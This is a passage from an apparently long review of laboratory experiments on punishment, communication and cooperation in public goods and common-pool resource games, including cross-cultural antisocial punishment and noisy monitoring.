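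Scrambling the data on whether groups could chat raised the prediction error by 60 percent. Scrambling where the money started raised it by 18 percent, the number of rounds by 11.5 percent, and the availability of rewards by 4.6 percent. Chat was therefore about three times as important as the next feature for predicting the result, but this doesn't mean it raised groups' earnings threefold. Chat ranked first in all five models that the researchers tried, but the order of the other features varied.

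The researchers suggest that groups with chat can agree on how much to give and whom to punish, so fewer fines are arbitrary or vengeful, though their experiment didn't test this explanation directly. Chat also let players find opportunities that nobody had planned for. In one game with rewards, 15 players used it to organise a ring in which they spent all their coins rewarding one another every round. The group's efficiency reached 27, on a scale where full cooperation is 1, and the researchers excluded the group from the analysis.

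In Alsobay's games, more rounds made punishment more worthwhile only when players could chat, and the benefit was weaker if players could see one another's earnings. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which groups that couldn't talk gained from punishment over 50 rounds. But Alsobay's games stopped at 30 rounds, so punishment may still benefit such groups in very long games.

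When the money started in the fund, punishment worked better than in the usual version if players could take out any amount, but worse if they had to take out all or nothing. The researchers did not predict this pattern, and they call many of the interactions they found counterintuitive, so it needs a separate test.

The cost and force of a fine hardly improved the model's predictions. This is surprising because experimenters have studied both features a great deal. In 2008, for instance, Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann found that groups gave more when each token spent on punishment took more from its target. Both results could be right if the force of a fine matters among silent players in one fixed game but matters little compared with the differences between games. Alternatively, as Alsobay and colleagues suggest, their model may have picked up quirks of the first wave and so missed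 a real effect.

### Could experts have predicted it?

The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the same 20 results. The model had a lower average error than any of these forecasters. It explained 53 percent of the variation between games, while the academics' average forecast explained 2 percent and the public's 5 percent. The model's typical error was about 4.5 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 6.5 for the academics' average forecast and 6.6 for always guessing the first-wave average.

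The academics were unpaid, and only six were people the researchers had contacted because they had published on public goods games. The comparison rests on 20 games, and the confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics narrowly includes zero. The best member of the public almost matched the model, though the best of 500 guessers will be partly lucky. Still, the academics as a group did no better than the public, which suggests that people had not learned how the features combine from decades of findings about single features.

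In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, who led the project with Alsobay, warns of a large gap between these games and real settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in their own setting instead of applying the results directly.

### Fines and talk in a shared resource

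All of Alsobay's games were public goods games, in which each token given helps the others by the same amount. Two teams have compared talk and fines directly in games with more complicated payoffs. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, used the harvesting game in which five people collect tokens that grow back next to existing ones. The 165 participants played in 33 groups. Each group had three periods with chat, fines or both, and three periods with neither. Half the groups played the periods with neither first. Players could fine each other at any moment while harvesting, paying 1 token to take 2 from the target.

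Groups that started without chat or fines collected every token on the screen in about 90 seconds of a four-minute period. Chat then raised their earnings significantly, often because they agreed to leave the tokens alone for a while so that more could grow. Fines without chat lowered earnings even before the researchers subtracted what the fines cost, although players imposed only about three per period.

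The players' explanations suggest why. Players who could talk said they mainly fined people for breaking the group's agreement. Those who could not talk fined people for harvesting too fast or holding too many tokens, and said fear of retaliation made them reluctant to fine at all. The fear seems exaggerated, since punished players retaliated only 13 percent of the time without chat and 9 percent with it, but it may still have discouraged fines.

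When the experimenters took away talking and fines for the last three periods, groups that had only talked kept their earnings, while those that had also been able to fine earned significantly less. The drop occurred where players had actually used fines, and the researchers suggest that punishing one another had eroded their agreements. But people probably fine more in groups that already get on badly, and such groups might have stopped cooperating anyway. There were only five or six groups per treatment, too few to separate the two explanations.

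Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, reached a similar conclusion with a resource whose returns fall as people use it more. Fines did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not players could talk. Talk was significantly more effective than fines, and groups that could talk did not need them.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Promoting cooperation in nonlinear social dilemmas through peer punishment* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2014), compared an ordinary public goods game with two nonlinear games, one of them a common-pool resource game. Fines improved cooperation in all three, but they did less in the nonlinear games and took longer to work. The results of the two studies therefore differ on whether silent fines help at all with a shared resource, but both suggest that fines help less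 there than in the standard game.

### Why a nonlinear payoff weakens fines

In a linear game such as the standard public goods game, giving more is always better for the group, so anyone who gives less than the rest is an obvious target for punishment.

In the Indiana common-pool resource game, players have to work out from a table or formula that the group does best when each player puts in 4.5 tokens. They can't tell from the screen whether someone who put in 8 tokens is cheating or has misjudged the best total. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the weaker effect of fines to this complexity, which makes it harder for players to identify the choices that are best for the group.

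A second difficulty is that when fines make one player put in less, the others can earn more by putting in more. Suppose all eight players start at the equilibrium of 8 tokens each and fines push one of them down to 4.5. The return per token rises, so each of the other seven earns most by putting in about 8.4. If they do, the total falls only from 64 to 63.6, and the group's gain rises from 128 cents to 134, out of a possible 324. In the standard public goods game, by contrast, a fined player who starts giving 20 tokens raises the group's earnings by 12, and the others' best choice stays the same. They may even give more, since many people match what others do.

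Fining one person in a commons achieves little unless the others also hold back. A group that can talk can work out the best total to take and agree on everyone's share before anyone needs to be fined.

Communication has limits too, particularly when members disagree about what a fair share is. *Covenants before the swords*, a working paper on groups with unequal members, reports that talking early helps such groups, but that there are limits to how well they govern themselves. Alsobay's experiment could not show these limits, because every player received the same 20 coins a round.

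### Groups that choose their own rules

In all these experiments the researchers decided whether players could punish. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let the players choose. At the start of each of 30 rounds, 84 participants each joined either a community where members could pay to fine or reward one another or one where they could not. Each community had its own fund, and everyone could see how people in both were doing.

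In the first round only about a third of participants chose the community with sanctions. By the end more than nine in ten had joined it and were giving nearly all their money, while contributions in the other community had fallen to almost nothing. The first to join included many people willing to punish, and once free riders learned to expect fines, members rarely had to pay to impose them. People then moved to where they could earn more. But this depended on the communities having separate funds, so that people outside got nothing from the cooperation inside, whereas fishers who stay out of a strict association still share the sea with its members.

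Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied that harder case in 2009. Four players shared one fund and could set up an institution that penalised members who contributed less than all their tokens. Joining was voluntary, members shared the cost, and the institution took effect only if every member voted for it. Players who did not join could keep their tokens and still receive their share of the fund.

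With the payoffs of the standard game, three selfish players should accept an institution without the fourth, because they each earn 24 tokens before the running cost instead of 20, even though the outsider earns 44. The real players often refused, which means that one holdout can leave everyone worse off. Most of the institutions they set up included all four players, and those raised both contributions and earnings. People seem to have been willing to bind themselves as long as nobody could take advantage of it, as conditional cooperators would be.

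Choosing a rule may itself make the rule work better, but Ostrom's covenant experiments did not settle whether it does. In 2010 Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this directly. Their players voted on whether to fine people who defected in a prisoner's dilemma, and a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random. The fine increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even among people who had voted the same way.

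The students in Erfurt who designed their own rules had the most freedom. *Designing Institutions for Social Dilemmas* (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2016) describes those rules in more detail. Nearly all the teams avoided letting players fine one another, and most of their penalties automatically took points from whoever had given least. No team added a chat room, although talk has worked well in other experiments. Teams preferred to write their own messages to the players, using moral appeals or a story in which the fund paid for a school in Afghanistan, and rules with such messages tended to do well.

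One team of researchers hid all contributions and threatened to penalize the lowest contributor heavily at the end unless the group reached a target. With a target of 834 tokens out of a possible 2,000, the group gave 1,271. The researchers then doubled the target to 1,667. The next group fell 120 tokens short, and the penalty destroyed so much money that the researchers abandoned the idea.

All six rule sets in the first tournament took points from low contributors, and some destroyed the points. In the last tournament only three of the six took points, and all three redistributed them or made low contributors pay the costs of running the rules, which avoids much of the waste in ordinary fines. In that tournament, rules with penalties ranked above average for efficiency for the first time, though three rule sets are too few to show that redistribution was the reason.

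## Punishment of cooperators, and differences between societies

The student teams in Erfurt had good reason to be wary of letting players fine each other, because players sometimes fine the people who give the most. Some of Ostrom's players did this in the Indiana common-pool resource game, but economists largely ignored it for years because such fines were rare compared with fines on free riders. Experimenters later ran the public goods game beyond the usual universities and found places where players fined cooperators almost as heavily as free riders.

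### What counts as antisocial punishment

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, call a fine antisocial if the person fined contributed at least as much as the punisher, whatever the motive. The clearest case is a player who gave 3 tokens and fines someone who gave 20. A fine between two players who each gave 20 also counts, as does any fine by a player who gave nothing, even if the person fined is another free rider.

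A player may impose such a fine for several reasons. She may be taking revenge for a fine she received earlier, or she may have misread the screen. She may also expect a high contributor to fine her and want to hit back in advance. Everyone buys deduction points at the same moment, so her fine can't prevent the one she expects, but it ensures that she isn't the only one to lose money. Or she may simply want the other player to have less.

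The measure can also miss spite. A spiteful player who punishes people at random will fine some free riders, and those fines look like ordinary enforcement.

### Sixteen student pools under the same rules

Herrmann and his colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. They chose students of similar age and middle-class background, most of whom did not know one another, so that the participant pools would differ as little as possible except in their society. Everyone played the standard punishment design, in which each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the person fined. Each group kept the same members for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it.

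| Pool, from least to most antisocial punishment | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
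| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

The pools differed only slightly in how hard they punished free riders, but differed greatly in how they treated people who gave as much as the punisher or more. Students in Boston hardly ever fined such people, while those in Muscat fined them about as harshly as free riders. Punishment raised contributions in 11 pools, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments with comparable rules in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

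In the games without punishment, the eight pools with the least antisocial punishment gave 8.7 tokens on average and the other eight gave 8.5. With punishment, the averages were 15.8 and 10.0. The students in the second group therefore weren't less willing to cooperate in general, and gave much less only when students could fine one another. Across the 16 pools, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions under punishment was −0.90, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly reversed.

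Part of this gap was there from the start. Pools that later spent the most on antisocial punishment already gave less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had received a fine. Players in these pools may have guessed how others would use the fines.

Fines on low contributors also raised their contributions less where antisocial punishment was common. In all but one pool, people who gave less than their group's average and received a fine gave more in the next round, but the increase was significant in only 11 pools. This makes sense, because giving more is a poor way to escape punishment if high contributors also get fined.

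The researchers also compared groups within the same pool that had started at the same level of giving. In the later rounds, players gave about 1.3 fewer tokens each for every extra point of antisocial punishment in their group, and about half a token more for every extra point against free riders. This is better evidence than the comparison between cities, because it draws on 273 groups and doesn't depend on national differences. It doesn't prove that the fines caused the lower giving, since a group whose members get on badly may both fine its cooperators and give less.

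### What sixteen pools can show about norms and law

Herrmann and colleagues then used two measures from outside the laboratory to examine what distinguishes the societies. The first, norms of civic cooperation, comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries how justified they think it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they are not entitled to, or dodge fares on public transport. The second, the rule of law, combines many indicators of how much people trust the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts.

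Students from countries with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law fined cooperators more. Students from countries with strong civic norms also fined free riders more heavily, but the rule of law made no significant difference to those fines. The researchers conclude that peer punishment works better where formal institutions work well, and so complements the law instead of replacing it.

In the experiment, groups of similar students played by the same rules but responded very differently to the power to fine, so researchers cannot assume that a result from Zurich or Boston will hold elsewhere.

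The study provides much less evidence about why societies differ in antisocial punishment. Its 16 pools come from 15 countries, because Zurich and St. Gallen are both Swiss. The regressions on antisocial punishment use nearly 20,000 observations, but everyone from the same country has the same score for norms and law, so there are in effect about 15 data points for testing the link between those scores and antisocial punishment. The published margins of error treat each group of four as independent, which probably makes the link look more certain than it is. With 15 points, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

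Countries with strong civic norms also tend to be richer, more democratic and more individualistic, and 15 data points are too few to separate these influences. Antisocial punishment was also highly significantly related to several other indicators, including a common measure of individualism. In a commentary on the study, Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit this pattern, since the students in Chengdu seldom fined cooperators. The surveys also describe the average citizen, while the players were students at one place in each country, so the result for Athens may not hold for Greeks in general.

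### Russians outside the university

Two of the same researchers studied variation within one country in *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2011), with 566 young and older Russians from towns and villages. The figures here come from their working paper, *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2006). Groups of three played a public goods game once without punishment and once with it, in varying order.

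The option to punish did not significantly raise contributions in any of the four populations. Older town dwellers gave an average of 9.0 tokens with punishment and 10.7 without. The next table compares spending on antisocial punishment with spending on fines against free riders, and also includes the Zurich students from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment.

| Participants | Antisocial punishment relative to punishment of free riders | Earnings lost when players could punish |
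|---|---|---|
| Older town dwellers | 78% | 44.5% |
| Young villagers | 70% | 39.7% |
| Young town dwellers | 39% | 29.2% |
| Older villagers | 35% | 44.6% |
| Zurich students | 23% | 13.7% |

The losses are large partly because the game lasted one round, which left no time to earn back the cost of the fines. But the Zurich students, who also met each other only once, lost far less.

The four Russian populations live under the same national laws, yet the ratio ranged from 35 to 78 percent. Neither age nor living in a town explains the variation, since older villagers had the lowest ratio and young villagers one of the highest. Highly educated people and members of voluntary organisations were more likely to fine cooperators, which does not fit well with the idea that antisocial punishment comes from weak civic norms.

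### Trust and punishment in 18 societies

In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) pooled experiments that others had run, comparing 83 studies from 18 countries according to the news report *Punishment promotes human cooperation when people trust each other* (2013). They took each country's level of trust from surveys that asked whether other people can generally be trusted. Punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies than in low-trust ones.

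Yamagishi found that the people who trusted others least paid the most into a punishment fund. This is compatible with Balliet and Van Lange's finding, because Yamagishi measured who pays for punishment, while they measured its effect on cooperation. People who distrust others may want punishment more but benefit less from it.

The two sets of findings agree that punishment raises cooperation less in some societies than in others, and that it tends to work better where strangers can rely on each other. However, they support each other less than it appears. Balliet and Van Lange measured how much punishment raised cooperation, but did not show that fines on cooperators explain its smaller effect in low-trust countries. Herrmann's team had covered 15 countries, so their data probably make up much of the non-Western evidence in the later meta-analysis. *Punishment*, a review of the field, notes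 that punishment also worked better in wealthier societies, so the apparent effect of trust may partly reflect wealth. It adds that the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies in which punishment worked were more likely to be published.

Cooperation without punishment seems to vary less between societies. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, pooled experiments on cooperation among strangers and found similar levels of cooperation in all the societies they covered. They suggest that earlier research exaggerated the differences. This fits the near-identical averages in the two halves of Herrmann's table.

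### Why would anyone fine a cooperator?

The most obvious explanation for antisocial punishment is blind revenge of the kind seen in the Indiana game. Herrmann and colleagues found that players who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The effect was highly significant in seven pools, weakly significant in two, and not significant in the other seven.

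Revenge for fines can't be the whole explanation, though, because antisocial punishment was common in experiments in Russia where each person had only one chance to punish and nobody had been fined before. Those players may have retaliated in advance against people they expected to fine them, or they may have had another motive.

One candidate is dislike of people who make others look bad. If three players give little and a fourth gives everything, the fourth shows the others up. In ordinary groups of four, it is hard to tell whether punishers single out the most generous player or just fine somebody who gave more than they did. Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014), in *Justine Effect*, therefore used groups of 12 at a Czech university, with 118 players whom they reshuffled after every round. (The title refers to the virtuous and much-abused heroine of a novel by the Marquis de Sade.)

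Overall, people who gave less received more fines. The pattern reversed in the top quarter of contributors, and the highest contributors received about twice as many penalty marks as others in the upper half, 0.31 against 0.16 on average. Those who gave well above everyone else received 0.47. These averages are small compared with the overall average of 1.64 marks per player, but the safest contribution seems to have been somewhat above average and short of the top. Of the 118 players, 25 repeatedly or severely fined people who did not deserve it, and 15 of them fined the top contributor at least once. They were mostly low contributors themselves.

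Some people may also punish cooperators to compete for status, since a fine that takes more from the target than it costs the punisher improves the punisher's relative position. Kuběna and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that supports this. When fines took more from the target than from the punisher, free riders spent 46 percent of their punishment money on cooperators. When a fine cost both sides the same, nobody fined a cooperator. But status does not explain why anyone would fine the most generous player. She has given her money away and is usually the poorest in the group, so a free rider is already ahead of her without fining her.

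*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani, 2016) used a simpler game with online workers in the United States and India. One player could take 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to reduce the first player's money by 30 cents. Antisocial punishment meant fining a partner who had taken nothing. The American players seldom did this. The Indian players punished more overall, and as long as theft did not leave them poorer than their partner, they fined thieves and honest partners alike. Because a partner who had taken nothing gave no cause for revenge, the researchers think some people punish to improve their relative position. Only 176 of the punishers were Indian, and workers on one website are an even narrower sample than students.

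Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in collectivist societies, who cooperate mostly within close networks, may treat strangers in a laboratory as outsiders. The Russian data, which include how many of the other participants each person knew, allow a rough check. Older villagers knew 43 percent of the others and older town dwellers only 3 percent, and the villagers fined cooperators much less, as the theory predicts. Young villagers also knew more of the others than young town dwellers did (25 percent against 9 percent), but they fined cooperators more, contrary to the theory. Rivalry with another group does not seem to matter either, since Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that it left the punishment of cooperators unchanged.

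Carelessness may explain some punishment of cooperators. In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), players who had to memorise long numbers while playing fined cooperators more, but not free riders. Purely random mistakes should have increased fines for both groups. It seems more likely that some people feel an impulse to fine cooperators and usually suppress it when they have time to think. *The cost of noise* reports that antisocial punishment also rises when the outcome of a fine is uncertain.

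### Do people punish whoever is different?

Another explanation is conformity. If most people in a group free ride, others may fine a generous player just for being different. Fines on free riders and fines on cooperators would then have the same cause, and who gets fined would depend on which behaviour is common. This would explain why antisocial punishment and low contributions go together.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this. In the first, 544 people played 25 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. After each round, a player could give up 1 to 3 points to take 10 to 30 from the partner. A computer played the partners, and either 60 or 40 percent of them cooperated. The researchers told participants beforehand whether most partners would cooperate or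 defect.

Defectors fined a rare cooperator much less often than cooperators fined a rare defector, although the two rates should be equal if people punish whoever breaks with the majority. Defectors also fined cooperators more when cooperation was common, the opposite of what conformity predicts. Cooperators did punish defectors more when most partners cooperated, which fits conformity.

The second finding makes sense if antisocial punishment is a reaction to pressure. The computer always fined participants who defected against a cooperating partner, so defectors who met mostly cooperators received many fines. Punishing cooperators in response would be closer to revenge, or to resentment of do-gooders, than to conformity. The test is limited because a 60 percent majority is a weak norm, and strangers who meet for one round have little reason to enforce one. In lasting communities, people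 punish harmless behaviour for breaking a custom. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives norms of sexual purity as an example.

No single motive explains all the evidence. Revenge has the most direct support in repeated games, but in games with nothing to avenge, the explanation must include some wish to get ahead of others or bring them down.

### When the lowest contribution decides

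Whether players fine cooperators also depends on the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two versions of a public goods game with students in Valencia, chosen because southern European players had fined cooperators heavily in earlier experiments. Each of four players had 50 units. In the linear version, the fund paid every member half of the total contributions. In the weakest-link version, it paid every member twice the lowest contribution. A dam works this way, since it holds back water only up to the height of its lowest section. The two versions pay the same if everyone gives the same amount.

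Suppose three players give 50 and the fourth gives 10. In the linear game she earns 120 and the others earn 80 each. If a fine persuades her to give 50 as well, her earnings fall to 100. In the weakest-link game she earns 60 and the others earn 20 each. If she raises her contribution to 50, she earns 100, so a fine there pushes her towards a choice that would earn her more anyway.

Groups played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. When players had the chance to fine someone who had given more, they did so 33 percent of the time in the linear game and 8 percent of the time in the weakest-link game. Punishment raised the amount the fund provided from 41 to 60 percent of the maximum in the linear game, and from 53 to 83 percent in the weakest-link game. After subtracting the cost of fines, 11 of the 15 linear groups earned less than they had without punishment, and 11 of the 14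 weakest-link groups earned more.

The same kind of students therefore used the same fines well in one game and badly in the other, which is evidence against antisocial punishment being a fixed trait of a culture. But cooperating in the weakest-link game takes less goodwill, because a player who expects the others to give 50 does best by giving 50. Players only have to agree on a level and trust each other to reach it. Fines also always came in the second half, after 20 rounds of practice. And the result comes from one university, so it may not hold in other places where players fine cooperators.

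### Where cooperative norms come from

The comparison of 16 pools can't show whether good institutions produce cooperative norms or cooperative people build good institutions. Rustagi (2024), in *Historical Self-Governance and Norms of Cooperation*, uses a historical accident in medieval Switzerland to try to tell which. In 1218 the last duke of the House of Zaehringen died without an heir, a few years after his only child had died. His imperial fiefs, lands he had administered for the Holy Roman Emperor, came directly under the emperor and began to govern themselves. Neighbouring areas stayed under feudal nobles for almost 600 years, until Napoleon's reforms of 1803 freed them.

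Because the dynasty died out by chance, the areas that gained self-government early were not chosen for being more cooperative. Rustagi reports that the two kinds of area were similar in geography, prosperity and education at the time. Over the following centuries, people in the self-governing areas had to attend council meetings, and no single group could dictate policy, so they learned to trade concessions.

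Rustagi paired Swiss citizens who were strangers in a one-shot public goods game with 100 francs each. They filled in a contribution table like that of Fischbacher and colleagues. People from historically self-governing municipalities showed twice as much conditional cooperation as people from other municipalities. They also disapproved more of cheating on taxes and falsely claiming benefits, and their municipalities have had higher referendum turnout for 150 years.

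All Swiss municipalities now govern themselves under the same national law, so today's national institutions cannot explain the gap. Rustagi argues that families passed the norms on. Among people who had moved and now lived in the same canton, those born in a historically self-governing municipality cooperated more than those born elsewhere. Records of family names show that few families relocated in earlier centuries, so today's residents mostly descend from people who lived under the old arrangements. The historically self-governing municipalities also hold twice as many referendums as the rest, which may help sustain the norms.

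The method assumes that the end of the dynasty affected cooperation only by bringing self-government. Over 800 years, it could also have changed other things that shaped how people treat strangers, such as trade or religion. Rustagi measured conditional cooperation, not punishment. He did find stronger disapproval of tax and benefit fraud, which is nearly the same attitude that went with less antisocial punishment in Herrmann's data. His study is evidence that self-government can lead to such attitudes, but the further claim that they make people less likely to fine cooperators still depends on the comparison of 15 countries.

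## Cooperation when others' actions are hard to observe

In almost all the punishment experiments described so far, players saw exactly what everyone else had given, and fines always took the stated amount. People outside the laboratory rarely know this much. Fishers can't watch one another's nets at sea, and an AI company may be unable to check how much care its rivals take. Several teams have therefore repeated the games with errors in what players see, fines of uncertain size, or only a partial view of the resource.

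### Wrong signals about who gave

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, ran the standard public goods game with 192 people in Bonn, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. After everyone had contributed, the computer showed each player a figure for what each of the other three had given. Depending on the version, the figure was right every time, 90 percent of the time or half the time. When it was wrong, the computer had picked another number from 0 to 20 at random. It drew separately for each observer, so one player might see a generous member as a free rider while another saw her true contribution.

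Players knew how often the figures were wrong. Each round they received 10 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on fines. If nobody issued fines, each player earned 30 tokens a round when everyone free rode and 42 when everyone cooperated fully.

| Figures correct | Fines possible | Average contribution (of 20) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | about 35.5 |
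| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 35.3 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | about 35.5 |

(The last row uses data that Herrmann and colleagues collected in the same laboratory. The two approximate earnings follow from the average contributions and fines.)

Groups without fines contributed about the same whether or not the figures were reliable. When the figures were wrong half the time, groups that could fine earned significantly less than groups that could not. Fines raised the average contribution from 8.8 to 11.3 tokens, but the increase was not statistically significant and the fines cost far more than the gain. Errors of 10 percent hardly affected contributions, but earnings rose in the second half of the game with accurate figures and did not with 10 percent errors.

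Players fined one another in 25 percent of possible cases when the figures were wrong half the time, compared with 13 percent when they were always right, though the average fine was slightly smaller. The researchers had expected doubt to make people reluctant to punish. Much of the increase seems to have come from random figures making many contributors look like free riders. Once the researchers accounted for the shortfalls players saw, the number of fines no longer differed significantly between versions. Players reacted less strongly to each low figure when the figures were unreliable, but not by enough to offset the larger number of low figures.

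Misdirected fines also discouraged giving. For each punishment point they received, people who had given less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while people who had given the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. These responses did not differ significantly between the versions, so players apparently made little allowance for honest mistakes.

### False accusations and the strength of fines

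Errors matter more as a group becomes more cooperative. Suppose that free riders are always publicly recorded as not contributing, and that contributors are wrongly recorded that way 10 percent of the time. Among 100 players, the average number of accusations is as follows.

| Free riders | Contributors wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 20 | 8 | 29% |
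| 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

When free riders are few, most players accused of free riding have therefore contributed. In a group of three where everyone always gives, at least one member is falsely recorded as not giving in 27 percent of rounds, and each member can expect five false records in 50 rounds. A group that has learned to cooperate rarely needs to fine anyone if its information is perfect, but with these errors, a group that fines every bad record keeps paying for fines indefinitely.

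*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner 2011) used this error rule in an experiment with 339 people at the University of New South Wales. Groups of three played 50 rounds. In each round, a player gave all or none of her 20 tokens, with an MPCR of 0.5. All members of a group saw the same records. Some groups could not fine, some had ordinary fines that took 3 tokens for each token spent, and some had severe fines that took 6 and could push the fined player's earnings for the round below zero. Without fines, each player would have earned 20 tokens a round if no one gave and 30 if everyone did.

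| | No fines | Ordinary fines | Severe fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, correct records | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
| Average contribution, 10% errors | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Net earnings, correct records | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Net earnings, 10% errors | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

When records were correct, average earnings rose with the strength of the fines. When records contained errors, earnings fell and then rose as fines got stronger, so groups with ordinary fines earned the least. Their contributions created 4.8 tokens per player per round, but fines and fees destroyed 5.7, leaving them poorer than if nobody had contributed or fined anyone. In groups with severe fines, contributions created 8.0 tokens, and fines and fees destroyed 4.5.

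The average fines may explain why the strength of punishment mattered. A player gained 10 tokens by keeping her 20 instead of contributing them. When records contained errors, free riders lost about 5 tokens more than contributors did under ordinary fines, and about 7.6 more under severe fines. Ordinary fines were expensive for the group but offset only about half of the gain from free riding. These figures are averages over all groups, and some groups punished more heavily than others.

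Part of the U-shape is uncertain. The fall from 22.02 to 19.10 is significant in the researchers' regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages (p = 0.319). The advantage of severe over ordinary fines is significant in the group averages (p = 0.033), but severe fines did not clearly improve on having none. A longer game probably would not have made ordinary fines beneficial, because earnings were stable over the second half. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found that punishment raised earnings over 50 rounds, but their players saw every contribution correctly.

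### Fines that work only by chance

Players may also know who free rode but be unable to control how much a fine takes from them. In *The cost of noise*, 320 people from 41 countries played online in groups of four, with 10 coins a round and an MPCR of 0.5. In the control version, each coin spent on a fine took 3 coins from its target. In the other three, the computer drew this number at random, between 2 and 4, between 1 and 5, or between 0 and 6. The average was always 3, so a player who cared only about expected earnings had no reason to behave differently across versions.

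The chance that a player fined somebody in a given round rose from 35 percent in the control groups to 53 percent with the widest range, and average spending on fines rose from 1.95 to 2.8 coins. Spending on antisocial punishment more than doubled, from 0.42 to 0.93 coins. Contributions fell despite the additional fines, and the share of players who gave at least 8 of their 10 coins halved, from 62 to 31 percent. Many players settled on giving about half of their coins.

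Earnings dropped from 10.1 to 5.6 coins a round. Each extra coin spent on fines reduced the group's earnings by about four coins, counting the target's loss, so the additional fines account for roughly three-quarters of the drop and lower giving accounts for the rest. Even the control groups earned only about the 10 coins they would have earned if nobody had given or fined. The experiment had no version without fines, so it can't show directly whether such groups would have done better without them.

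The researchers suggest that unpredictable fines seem unfair and provoke spite, but they did not test this. Their data are consistent with noise lowering contributions by increasing antisocial punishment, since the link between noise and contributions was no longer significant once they accounted for punishment. An earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment by Duersch and Servátka found no effect of uncertain fines on punishment or cooperation, so the result may depend on the game.

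Another kind of uncertainty is whether a fine takes effect. Sousa (2010) found that fines did not promote cooperation when they were unlikely to be enforced against free riders.

### A partial view of the commons

In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, Janssen (2013) varied how much players could see in his team's token-harvesting game. Players in nine groups saw the whole screen, while those in 13 others saw only the tokens and people within six squares of their own figures. Every group played three four-minute periods with chat beforehand and three without, in varying order.

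Groups with a limited view did better in the first period, collecting more than groups that could see everything, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Janssen explains this by conditional cooperation, in which people who start out expecting restraint take longer to notice a greedy neighbour if they can't see her, so they hold back for longer.

Over time, groups that could talk improved by about 52 tokens per period with a full view but only 20 with a limited one. Groups that could not talk declined by about 30 tokens per period with a limited view and hardly at all with a full one. Players made the same kinds of agreement in both versions, such as dividing the screen into five areas and leaving isolated tokens alone so that others could grow around them. They were worse at keeping these agreements when they could not check on one another.

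In the limited-view groups, players took more isolated tokens when nobody else was near enough to see them. This might partly reflect location, since other players may have left an area because they had already stripped it of tokens. But the gap was clearest in periods with chat, when players had agreed on what to leave, which suggests that some cheated when unobserved. With only four to seven groups per treatment, the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

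A few groups gathered in the middle of the screen at the start so that everyone could see the others were waiting. Janssen describes real communities that solve the problem similarly. In some Alpine villages, people cut timber together on one set day, divide it into equal stacks and assign the stacks by lot. Nobody has to count anyone's trees, because anyone who cuts wood on another day is plainly breaking the rule.

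### Outside rules with few inspections

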